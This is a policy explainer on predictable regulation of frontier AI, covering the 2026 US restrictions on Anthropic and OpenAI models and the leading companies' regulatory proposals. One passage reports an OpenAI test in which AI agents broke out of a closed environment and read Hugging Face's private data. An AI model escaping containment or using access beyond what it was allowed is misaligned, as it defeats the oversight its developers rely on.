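# Predictable regulation of frontier AI: what it does for investment, innovation and security

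## What does predictable regulation mean, and who is asking for it?

Regulation is predictable to the extent that a company can tell in advance what officials will require of it, who will decide, by when, on what grounds, and how long the rule will last. Many people in and around the AI industry argue that the most advanced AI needs rules of this kind. In July 2026, shortly after the US government had restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft president Brad Smith told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and added, "Without rules, businesses can't plan."

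Better planning would help Microsoft. Whether it would also help the public depends on how companies would use the certainty and what kind of rule they would be certain about.

### Frontier AI and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of one of these models at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten U.S. companies that make them.

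A law that applies to the "most capable" models needs a more precise definition of them. Several existing rules use the amount of computing that went into training, with a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) accepts that number as a placeholder but proposes replacing it with a test of what a model can do, because a computing threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* combines thresholds for computing, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and exempts start-ups. Capability is a better measure of danger than computing but is harder to plan around, because a company knows how much computing it will use before it starts training but finds out what the model can do only once the model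 exists.

Governments worry about four kinds of security risk. A model can enable a serious cyberattack. For example, an intruder with little skill might use it to find an unpatched flaw in a hospital's network and write a program to exploit it. A model can also help people make weapons, for instance by giving someone untrained in biology expert-level advice on producing a pathogen. Thieves can steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces, and then run it without the developer's safeguards. Finally, a model can act outside its developer's control. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (郑, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their closed environment. They entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and read some of its private data.

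In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of these risks depends on the safeguards developers build, how they test them, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold a model back. Any case for regulating frontier AI rests on a similar claim, since rules can reduce the danger only by changing what developers do.

### Five tests of predictability

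The predictability of a rule can be judged by five tests: published criteria, a named decision-maker, a time limit, a right to reasons and appeal, and durability across changes of government. A rule can pass some of these and fail others, so the word "predictable" alone is too loose for comparing rules.

A rule has published criteria if, before building or releasing a model, a company can read the standard that officials will apply. Nolan reported that in July 2026 the US government had not disclosed which models it would vet or who counted as a "trusted partner" with early access. Even when criteria are published, vague wording can leave a company unsure what is required. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines a European duty, of uncertain legal scope, to report serious incidents, and suggests that this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did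 not report one incident in May 2026. The industry analyst Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a similar concern about proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the process by which people make better AI. Without a definition, nobody could say whether a developer would break the rule by using a coding agent to improve its training software.

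The company also needs to know whose approval counts. After officials pressed OpenAI to delay a model, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the eventual release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). A company in that position can't be sure whether it needed permission or has it.

A time limit sets a deadline for the decision and settles what happens if officials miss it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a Google proposal under which companies would submit models for review up to thirty days before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a different framework, with a compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models. If CAISI doesn't finish in time, the developer may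 release anyway, which gives companies about as much certainty over timing as they could ask for. The institute objects that the requirement then has force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up. When an evaluation runs late, the company doesn't have to wait, and the public may be exposed to the risks of a model that hasn't been fully evaluated.

A right to reasons and appeal means that a company can learn why it was refused and ask someone else to review the decision. Google's proposal for annual audits includes a mild version, in which a company could respond to the findings and submit a plan of correction before the auditor finalises the report. A full appeal would let a court or tribunal overturn the decision. Published reasons also help other companies predict how officials will treat the next case.

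Durability is the hardest test for any one official to meet because it depends on their successors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models and governments held a summit on AI safety. The US federal government has since come to oppose states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Its position may change again because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry.

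A regime that fails most of these tests leaves officials with discretion, the power to decide case by case without criteria published beforehand.

### Predictability and stringency

Stringency is how much a rule demands or forbids. It varies independently of predictability, though people often confuse the two, perhaps because companies complain about them together. Four hypothetical countries illustrate the difference, each with a company that wants to release a model on 1 June.

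- Strict and predictable: the law bars every release until a government laboratory has run forty published tests, and a model that fails one of them stays off the market. The laboratory has ninety days, it explains its decisions in writing, and a court hears appeals. The company may hate this, but it can put it in the calendar.
- Strict and unpredictable: a minister may forbid any release "in the interest of security". The minister has stopped three of the last five and given no reasons, and the company can't see what set those three apart.
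- Lenient and predictable: the company sends a two-page notice to a named office ten days ahead. The office has no power to refuse, and all the main parties support the law.
- Lenient and unpredictable: no rule applies, and officials have let every model through so far. Ministers keep hinting that this will change, without giving details.

The company in the fourth country has no idea what it will pay next year. Because it pays nothing today, the country is easy to mistake for a free market.

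Unpredictable regulation is not the same as strict regulation. Suppose one regulator delays every model by exactly sixty days, while another tosses a coin for each model and delays it by either 120 days or not at all. The average delay is sixty days under both, so on that measure they are equally strict, but the second is less predictable. A company that would swap the second regulator for the first objects to unpredictability, and one that wants to be rid of both objects to the delay.

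Real proposals seldom change how predictable regulation is without also changing how strict it is. Google would have developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a discretionary government power to block releases. Google's plan is more predictable because it removes an official's discretion, and less strict because the official can no longer stop a release. A company's support for the plan therefore doesn't show which of the two changes the company wanted. Similarly, when a country makes both changes together, evidence on investment doesn't show which one had an effect.

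### The main tools

Governments have five main ways of regulating frontier AI, and they can combine them.

- Disclosure duties oblige a company to report facts about its models, its precautions and its accidents. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this type, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares; a federal proposal from the advocacy group ARI (2026) would add confidential quarterly filings on how far AI has automated AI research, with material changes due within four business days.
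- Pre-release testing is an examination of a model for dangerous abilities, by government or independent evaluators, before the public can use it. It yields information, and somebody needs a separate power to act on the result.
- A licence is a permission that a company must hold before it trains or releases a model. Microsoft and OpenAI both called for a licensing regulator in May 2023, CNN (2023) reported.
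- Liability makes a company pay for harm after the event, usually through the courts. Lorica notes how hard it can be to tell a fault in the model from a mistake by the business that deployed it.
- Export controls restrict what a company may supply to foreign buyers. The United States used them in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models, because, Smith said, it had no other tool, although legal experts told Nolan that nobody had designed them for models that customers reach over the internet.

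Liability is another example of how little strictness can have to do with predictability. It sets no requirements in advance, so a company can release whatever it likes, but a judge may decide years later what the company should have done.

### Who is arguing, and what they stand to gain

AI companies are one of the three groups that argue most about predictability. They know their own costs and schedules better than outsiders do, and have linked regulation with investment for years. In 2023 they told US lawmakers that good regulation would encourage more investment, according to Stars and Stripes (2023), which also observed that taking part in the discussion gave business leaders influence over the rules.

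These companies have commercial reasons to want predictable rules. Smith wants foreign customers to trust that American services will stay available, and said they wouldn't buy otherwise. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI has said it will not do so this year. A sudden ban would be a problem for any company trying to attract shareholders. The big developers also have the lawyers and security teams that a complex certification process requires, while start-ups would face "a much steeper climb", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Critics speak of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, made that charge against Amodei's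 latest plan, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The companies also disagree about what the rules should be, and Meta rejects review before release altogether. None of this makes their argument wrong, but a company's word that predictable rules would improve its behaviour is weak evidence that they would.

Industry analysts study how rules would change products, costs and firms' prospects, and they write largely for investors and managers. Lorica openly discloses that he thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely and prefers to apply existing laws sector by sector. Cedric Chehab, chief economist at the research firm BMI, said in *前沿AI风险引华盛顿与硅谷同步聚焦* (高 and 程, 2026) that he expects regulation to advance in a "stop and start" way, and that a country which tightened sharply before others would be at a competitive disadvantage. Analysts have less at stake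 in any particular rule than the companies do, but their audience wants to know what will happen to AI businesses, so their forecasts can easily leave out harm to everyone else.

Policy economists ask how rules change incentives, including when a firm will commit money to a project and who bears the cost if the project does damage. Tan Yinliang of the China Europe International Business School, who works on the economics of AI, gave 高 and 程 an example. A company that spends an extra month on safety tests bears the whole delay, while society shares the benefit. If every serious rival must run the same tests, the careful company no longer falls behind. Other policy researchers give more weight to the harm of holding AI back. According to 郑, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, wants clear, stable rules whose effects people can assess,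 and complains that the American debate neglects what society loses when it fails to use AI. Academics have a reputational stake in their theories, and think tanks depend on donors, some of whom have money at stake in the outcome.

### The claim, link by link

These groups all argue that predictable regulation benefits both innovation and security. A frontier model is very expensive to develop, and the developer cannot recover much of the money if officials later forbid the sale. Once a company knows the rules, it can work out what approval will cost and when the model can go on sale, so it commits money that it would otherwise hold back. It can also hire safety staff and reserve computing time for tests at the start of a project, when problems are cheaper to fix, instead of improvising in the week before launch. Its rivals face the same requirements, so it does not lose its lead by being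 careful. Officials, in turn, examine models whose developers have prepared for the examination.

Unpredictable regulation may also cause harm. The think tank Third Way, which favours compulsory review, warns that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models onto the market.

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) suggests judging proposals for governing AI by their underlying assumptions. The claim about predictable rules rests on at least six, any of which could be false.

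1. Officials can write criteria that track danger. The Council on Foreign Relations article denies that a settled science of frontier assessment exists. Models outgrow the tests, results carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and a certificate from one day says little about a system that changes the next.
2. The government will keep to its rule. A new majority may repeal it, or a frightening discovery may leave the regulator wishing it had never promised. Economists call a policy time-consistent when the regulator will still want to follow it once the moment comes.
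3. Uncertainty about rules is what holds investment back. Huamani and Chan trace the leaps in AI partly to competition between developers, and firms in a race may spend heavily whatever the rules are.
4. The extra investment spreads beyond the incumbents. Sacks's objection to Amodei's plan is that compliance brings fixed costs, which a large developer can absorb and the makers of many small custom models cannot.
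5. Foreseeable rules lead companies to do more safety work. Tan's example gives only partial support, because what protects the careful company there is a demanding rule that binds all its rivals. A perfectly predictable rule that asked for nothing would leave that company exactly where it was.
6. The safety work that the rules call for reduces the real danger. A developer that knows the tests can prepare for the tests and little else, and a danger that nobody thought to list falls outside them. Smith himself, while asking for rules that businesses can plan around, thought Washington right to act on Anthropic's model once it had information about an urgent cybersecurity risk.

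## What happened when the United States restricted AI models without published criteria?

In June 2026 the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without publishing the standard it applied to either company. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, too soon to reveal much about investment. But officials exercised discretion over real products, and the companies, their customers and their lawyers described the effects in some detail.

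### The voluntary review of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies sixty days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for showing the most capable models to the government.

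Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count. If so, it may give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing the model early to "trusted partners", whom it chooses with officials. The order sets no limit on how long the public then has to wait, although news reports described the process as up to a month of vetting before public release.

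The order doesn't authorise a compulsory licence, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Developers could still plan for it to some extent. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised them to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the thirty days.

### The directive of 12 June

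Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the agencies' deadline for designing the scheme. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of testing before the launch involving the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the company also maintained the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

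On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, with concerns that users could get past the models' safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. A day of tense calls between Anthropic and senior officials followed.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

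### The easing of the controls, and GPT-5.6

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, partly relented on 26 June and let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, but Fable stayed offline, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government had asked for a staggered release. *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (Riley, 2026) quotes a memo in which he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped a wider release would follow "a couple of weeks later". The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy. Nobody had explained how customers would be vetted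 or how long the vetting would last.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July.

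Fable's users lost access for nineteen days, and the public got GPT-5.6 thirteen days after the partners did. Under the June order, the government could have spent thirty days reviewing a model before even the partners saw it, so the length of the delays can't fully explain why companies were so upset. Anthropic lost Fable three days after launch, when customers had already begun to use it, and nobody could tell them when it would return. A company that expects a thirty-day review can promise its customers a later date. Besides being a surprise, the worldwide shutdown was a very strict measure while it lasted.

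### The legal power

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, can use such a letter to tell a company privately, without public consultation, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lawyers called the June letter unprecedented because of what Commerce used it to restrict.

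The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before used that regulation to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, or treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, covered only a model's weights.

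The hardest legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user receives answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

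Lawyers disagreed about how much this weakened the government's case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the authority was at least plausible, because export law covers information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of a model's answers might fit that description. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Commerce's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. Commerce might also argue that foreign rivals can extract the technology by training an imitation on a model's answers. The essay responds that the regulations on releases to foreign nationals inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It concludes by analogy that the possibility of imitation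 alone shouldn't turn access into an export.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, asked a judge to strike down the directive, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later without giving up its claim that it had the power to impose them.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

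Officials presented the directive as an emergency measure against a company they no longer trusted. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the reported vulnerability (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", in remarks reprinted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If this account is right, officials had little time to deal with a serious risk in a product already on sale, which is the kind of case defenders of discretion have in mind.

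Anthropic disputed most of it. The company said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, according to the think tank CEPA. It considered the flaw minor and said other public models had the same abilities. It argued that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if the government recalled every model with a flaw of this size.

Anthropic's statement supports giving the government the power to block releases, provided that a statute sets out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for a similar power in an essay days before the letter arrived. Anthropic's complaint about the shutdown is more credible because the company had asked for a fairly strict rule beforehand.

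Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the directive at a congressional hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that the Commerce Department's assessments come from CAISI. Other departments had not reviewed the letter, and he said the law didn't require them to. Yet Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because a strong safeguard can still leave a risk that officials won't accept. But the government hadn't published a risk threshold, so outsiders couldn't check whether Fable exceeded it.

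The lack of a threshold also made it harder for officials to answer suspicions about their motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, treated the June directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Published criteria would have let officials acting in good faith show that they would treat any company's model the same way.

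The government did win some concessions. Anthropic improved the safeguard in question, though the new version blocks more harmless requests. It also promised officials expanded early access to future models, a significant amount of computing power for government testing, and quick warning of serious flaws. An abrupt and unpredictable threat can evidently make a company do more for security, at least while the threat is recent. It is hard to say how much more, since Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for almost two years.

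### How the industry reacted

By late June, executives at frontier AI companies were telling Politico that the administration's ad hoc approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, points out that the mood had changed quickly, since the industry had donated heavily to Trump's campaign on the promise that he would leave AI alone. The executives' comparison is suggestive, but they were anonymous, and they risked little by favoring Biden's proposals when nobody was offering to bring them back.

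Microsoft's Brad Smith defended the decision to act on Fable and told Nolan that someone must assess frontier models before release. But he objected to the law used against Fable. He said the US government had wanted the model off the market for everyone, but the only law it could use was one about foreigners.

A better tool would presumably need a new law, but Mayer Brown suggests an easier improvement. Once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS could publish a control in a temporary category of the existing export list, where every developer could read the threshold. This would give the next company some warning, though it wouldn't settle whether remote use is an export.

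Some executives approved of the government's action. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said he felt "good" about it and that Europeans had mistaken a real security concern for an attempt to cut them off.

Security specialists were more critical. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) describes a letter published on 14 June in which more than 100 of them, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the directive. They argued that the restriction could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, because defenders would lose their best tools while Chinese developers were only months behind and China's government probably had private capabilities. They also described the Mythos models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and many of them regularly used other models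 for the same work. That weakens the case for the ban, since attackers could use those other models too, but it equally weakens the claim that defenders had lost something vital. The signatories also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future, a request that doesn't depend on either point.

Customers worried about whether they could rely on American models. A British lawmaker complained that the shutdown had cut hospitals and researchers off from vital tools overnight, Nolan reported, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the episode a lesson in depending on too few suppliers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether export law required them to check the nationality of people using their AI tools.

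Analysts focused on the lack of a procedure. In *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Forecast International doubted that the directive would survive a court challenge, partly because the government had improvised the authority for it without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government had undermined its own programme for selling American AI abroad by removing the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Bove saw a problem for Anthropic's planned share sale, since investors would have to allow for the chance of officials switching its models off again.

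Most of these reactions are predictions or complaints, and people who dislike a policy have reason to exaggerate the damage. Legion's lawsuit is somewhat stronger evidence that the shutdown harmed a customer, because suing the government takes time and money.

### The five tests

The table scores the executive order, the directive and the GPT-5.6 release separately, because officials used a different procedure each time.

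| Test | Executive order of 2 June | Directive to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Fail. The threshold is classified, though a developer can ask about its own model. | Fail. Anthropic got a private letter without details of the concern. | Fail. Officials published no standard for the model or its early customers. |
| Named decision-maker | Pass. The NSA director decides which models count. | Partial. Lutnick signed the letter, but Anthropic believed it already had the government's approval. | Fail. Two White House offices made the request, and the White House later said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. |
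| Time limit | Partial. Government access lasts up to thirty days, but the partners' head start has no limit. | Fail. The controls had no end date. | Fail. Altman could only hope for a couple of weeks. |
| Reasons and appeal | Fail. Companies get no enforceable rights. | Partial. The letter gave few reasons, but people could challenge it in court. | Fail. OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal against. |
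| Durability | Fail. Any president can revoke an executive order. | Fail. Lutnick withdrew the controls after eighteen days and may reimpose them. | Fail. OpenAI itself called the arrangement a "short-term step". |

It is hard to call any of the three procedures predictable, though some of these marks are debatable. A classified threshold, for example, may be a reasonable precaution if publishing it would tell attackers which models to look for.

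The government's request to OpenAI over the GPT-5.6 release fails every test, although it was much milder than the directive. OpenAI agreed, lost no existing product and launched the model publicly two weeks later. Anthropic suffered far more, but it had a signed letter with a legal basis that lawyers could examine and a judge could overturn. An informal request offers none of that, and refusing one is risky when the government has just shut down a rival's models.

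At the July hearing, Kessler said companies had learned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers don't follow the route in the June order. A developer can hardly treat the review as voluntary after that. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

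## What rules do the leading AI companies want?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the companies that would have to follow new federal rules, and each has proposed its own. They disagree most about who, if anyone, should be able to block the public release of a finished model. Anthropic and Microsoft would give the government that power. Meta wouldn't, Google has published two versions of its plan that seem to differ on this, and OpenAI has left the question open.

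### Anthropic: a power to block, with limits

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of that in several existing rules, but the revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups.

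A company with a finished model would test it for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. When it released the model, it would publish the results in a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safeguards. Every six months it would report on the risks of all its models together, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report would publish a review. If someone stole a model's weights, the company would have fifteen days to tell a government agency.

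The agency could act on four grounds:

- The company hadn't completed and published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

It could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already on sale. The framework doesn't require permission before each release, so a ban would mostly affect the next model.

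Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to ask a court to impose any penalty, and its emergency measures would lapse unless the court upheld them. It might have only "cabined discretion", meaning it could rely on the four grounds but not on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in fast-tracked court review. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce's letter arrived that month.

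The four grounds make the agency easier to predict, but someone still has to decide what counts as a "significant" risk, and under cabined discretion that would mainly be the evaluator. A company might therefore know who will judge its model but not what they will conclude. A good result would not protect the company in court either, because Anthropic wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, arguing that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

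Amodei has since asked for more. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. It also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and for governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei wanted to give companies enough time to make their models safe, not to halt training.

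His November essay would let the government block internal training and use as well as public releases, if the risk were "unacceptable". He wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. This power is broader and less predictable than the one in the June framework. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the proposal but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland is probably right, because even under a good process that makes officials explain their decisions, they would still have to judge how much risk is too much.

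### The 60- to 90-day pause

In the same essay, Amodei proposes a pause of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model helps to develop later ones. Axios reported this proposal in early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

The pause applies to using a new model for AI research, not to releasing it. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and meets all the other rules. It could sell the model that day, but its own researchers couldn't use it to improve the next one until 30 April, or 30 May under the longer pause. The aim is to stop AI from building better AI faster than people can check the results.

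A fixed number of days is easy to plan around, but Amodei would let an agency increase the number substantially, and someone would have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable than their predecessors.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that wants a much longer slowdown, has modelled the effects of the pause. His median estimate is that the pause, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

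Anthropic is trying a fourteen-day version on itself. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race. Lifland's model suggests the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

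### Microsoft: from licences to a power to halt

In 2023 Microsoft proposed that a new regulator license both the most powerful models and the data centres that train them. Pielemeier and colleagues explain that, as part of licensing, a company would have submitted its finished model for outside testing and waited for permission to deploy it.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (8 December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release, but only for models at the "true frontier". The results would help determine whether a model could be released and with what safeguards. Microsoft wants the government to be able to halt any frontier model it considers too dangerous, and wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027, according to Constantin (2026), *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law*.

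The testing wouldn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, because Microsoft wants to spare smaller developers from rules they can't meet. If an open model reached the frontier, this exemption would be hard to defend, since nobody can recall weights that people have copied.

Smith would forbid private companies from building AI applications designed to break encryption and from letting AI improve itself autonomously with unlimited computing power. Companies could plan for both bans fairly easily. The rest of Microsoft's plan is more open-ended. It would authorize the government in advance to respond if other capabilities became "too consequential" for companies to control alone. Officials would start by asking for information and extra tests, and could go as far as restricting computing power or putting it under stronger public control. Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030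 the most powerful computing might belong in a national laboratory instead of a company like Microsoft.

In July, Smith had complained that businesses can't plan without rules. Under his new proposal, they would know which steps the government might take but not what would trigger them. Microsoft argues that governance must be adaptable because AI is changing too quickly for anyone to predict. That is reasonable, but it means giving up some predictability.

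### OpenAI: a central tester

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a durable federal framework that builds on state laws and the June executive order and can change with the technology. CAISI would become the government's main evaluator of frontier models and would also measure how far AI is improving itself.

Under OpenAI's plan, mentioned earlier, CAISI must evaluate a finished model, but the developer may release it if CAISI runs late. What would happen if CAISI finished on time and found something alarming is less clear. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI hasn't said whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

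The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism, that OpenAI lists its requirements without saying which must come first. For example, companies can't publish comparable results until somebody has settled which tests they should all run.

OpenAI's leaders may be willing to go further than its blueprint. In July, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all wanted a single body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. AIAIAI.FYI reported that by December OpenAI's leaders were also saying companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Neither statement makes clear whether CAISI would have the final say.

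### Google: certification through FARO

Google proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Companies would pay for it, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*.

FARO would set safety standards. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met them. The developer could run its own tests, sign the certificate and launch without an official's approval. Audit firms would check the company once a year, at first mainly to see whether it had followed its own stated process. Because the company would have written that process, it could predict the audit's result quite well. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary. If they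 are, a company that expected a bad result could decline to be audited.

Google compares FARO with several existing organisations whose powers differ widely. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, can bar a broker from the industry, while the American Medical Association can't stop a doctor from practising. The comparison therefore doesn't show what FARO could do to a company that signed a false certificate.

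Hassabis published a stricter version in July, also modelled on FINRA. It includes the pre-release review of up to thirty days described earlier and, according to Constantin, would let the standards body restrict access to dangerous models. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar proposal, which Bessent had helped to develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Lawmakers who say they support "Google's plan" could mean either version, and a company with a risky model would fare very differently under the two.

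### Meta: access during training

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects review before release. In his essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, as summarised by Pielemeier and colleagues, he proposes that companies lend the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, then release the finished models when they like. He argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead.

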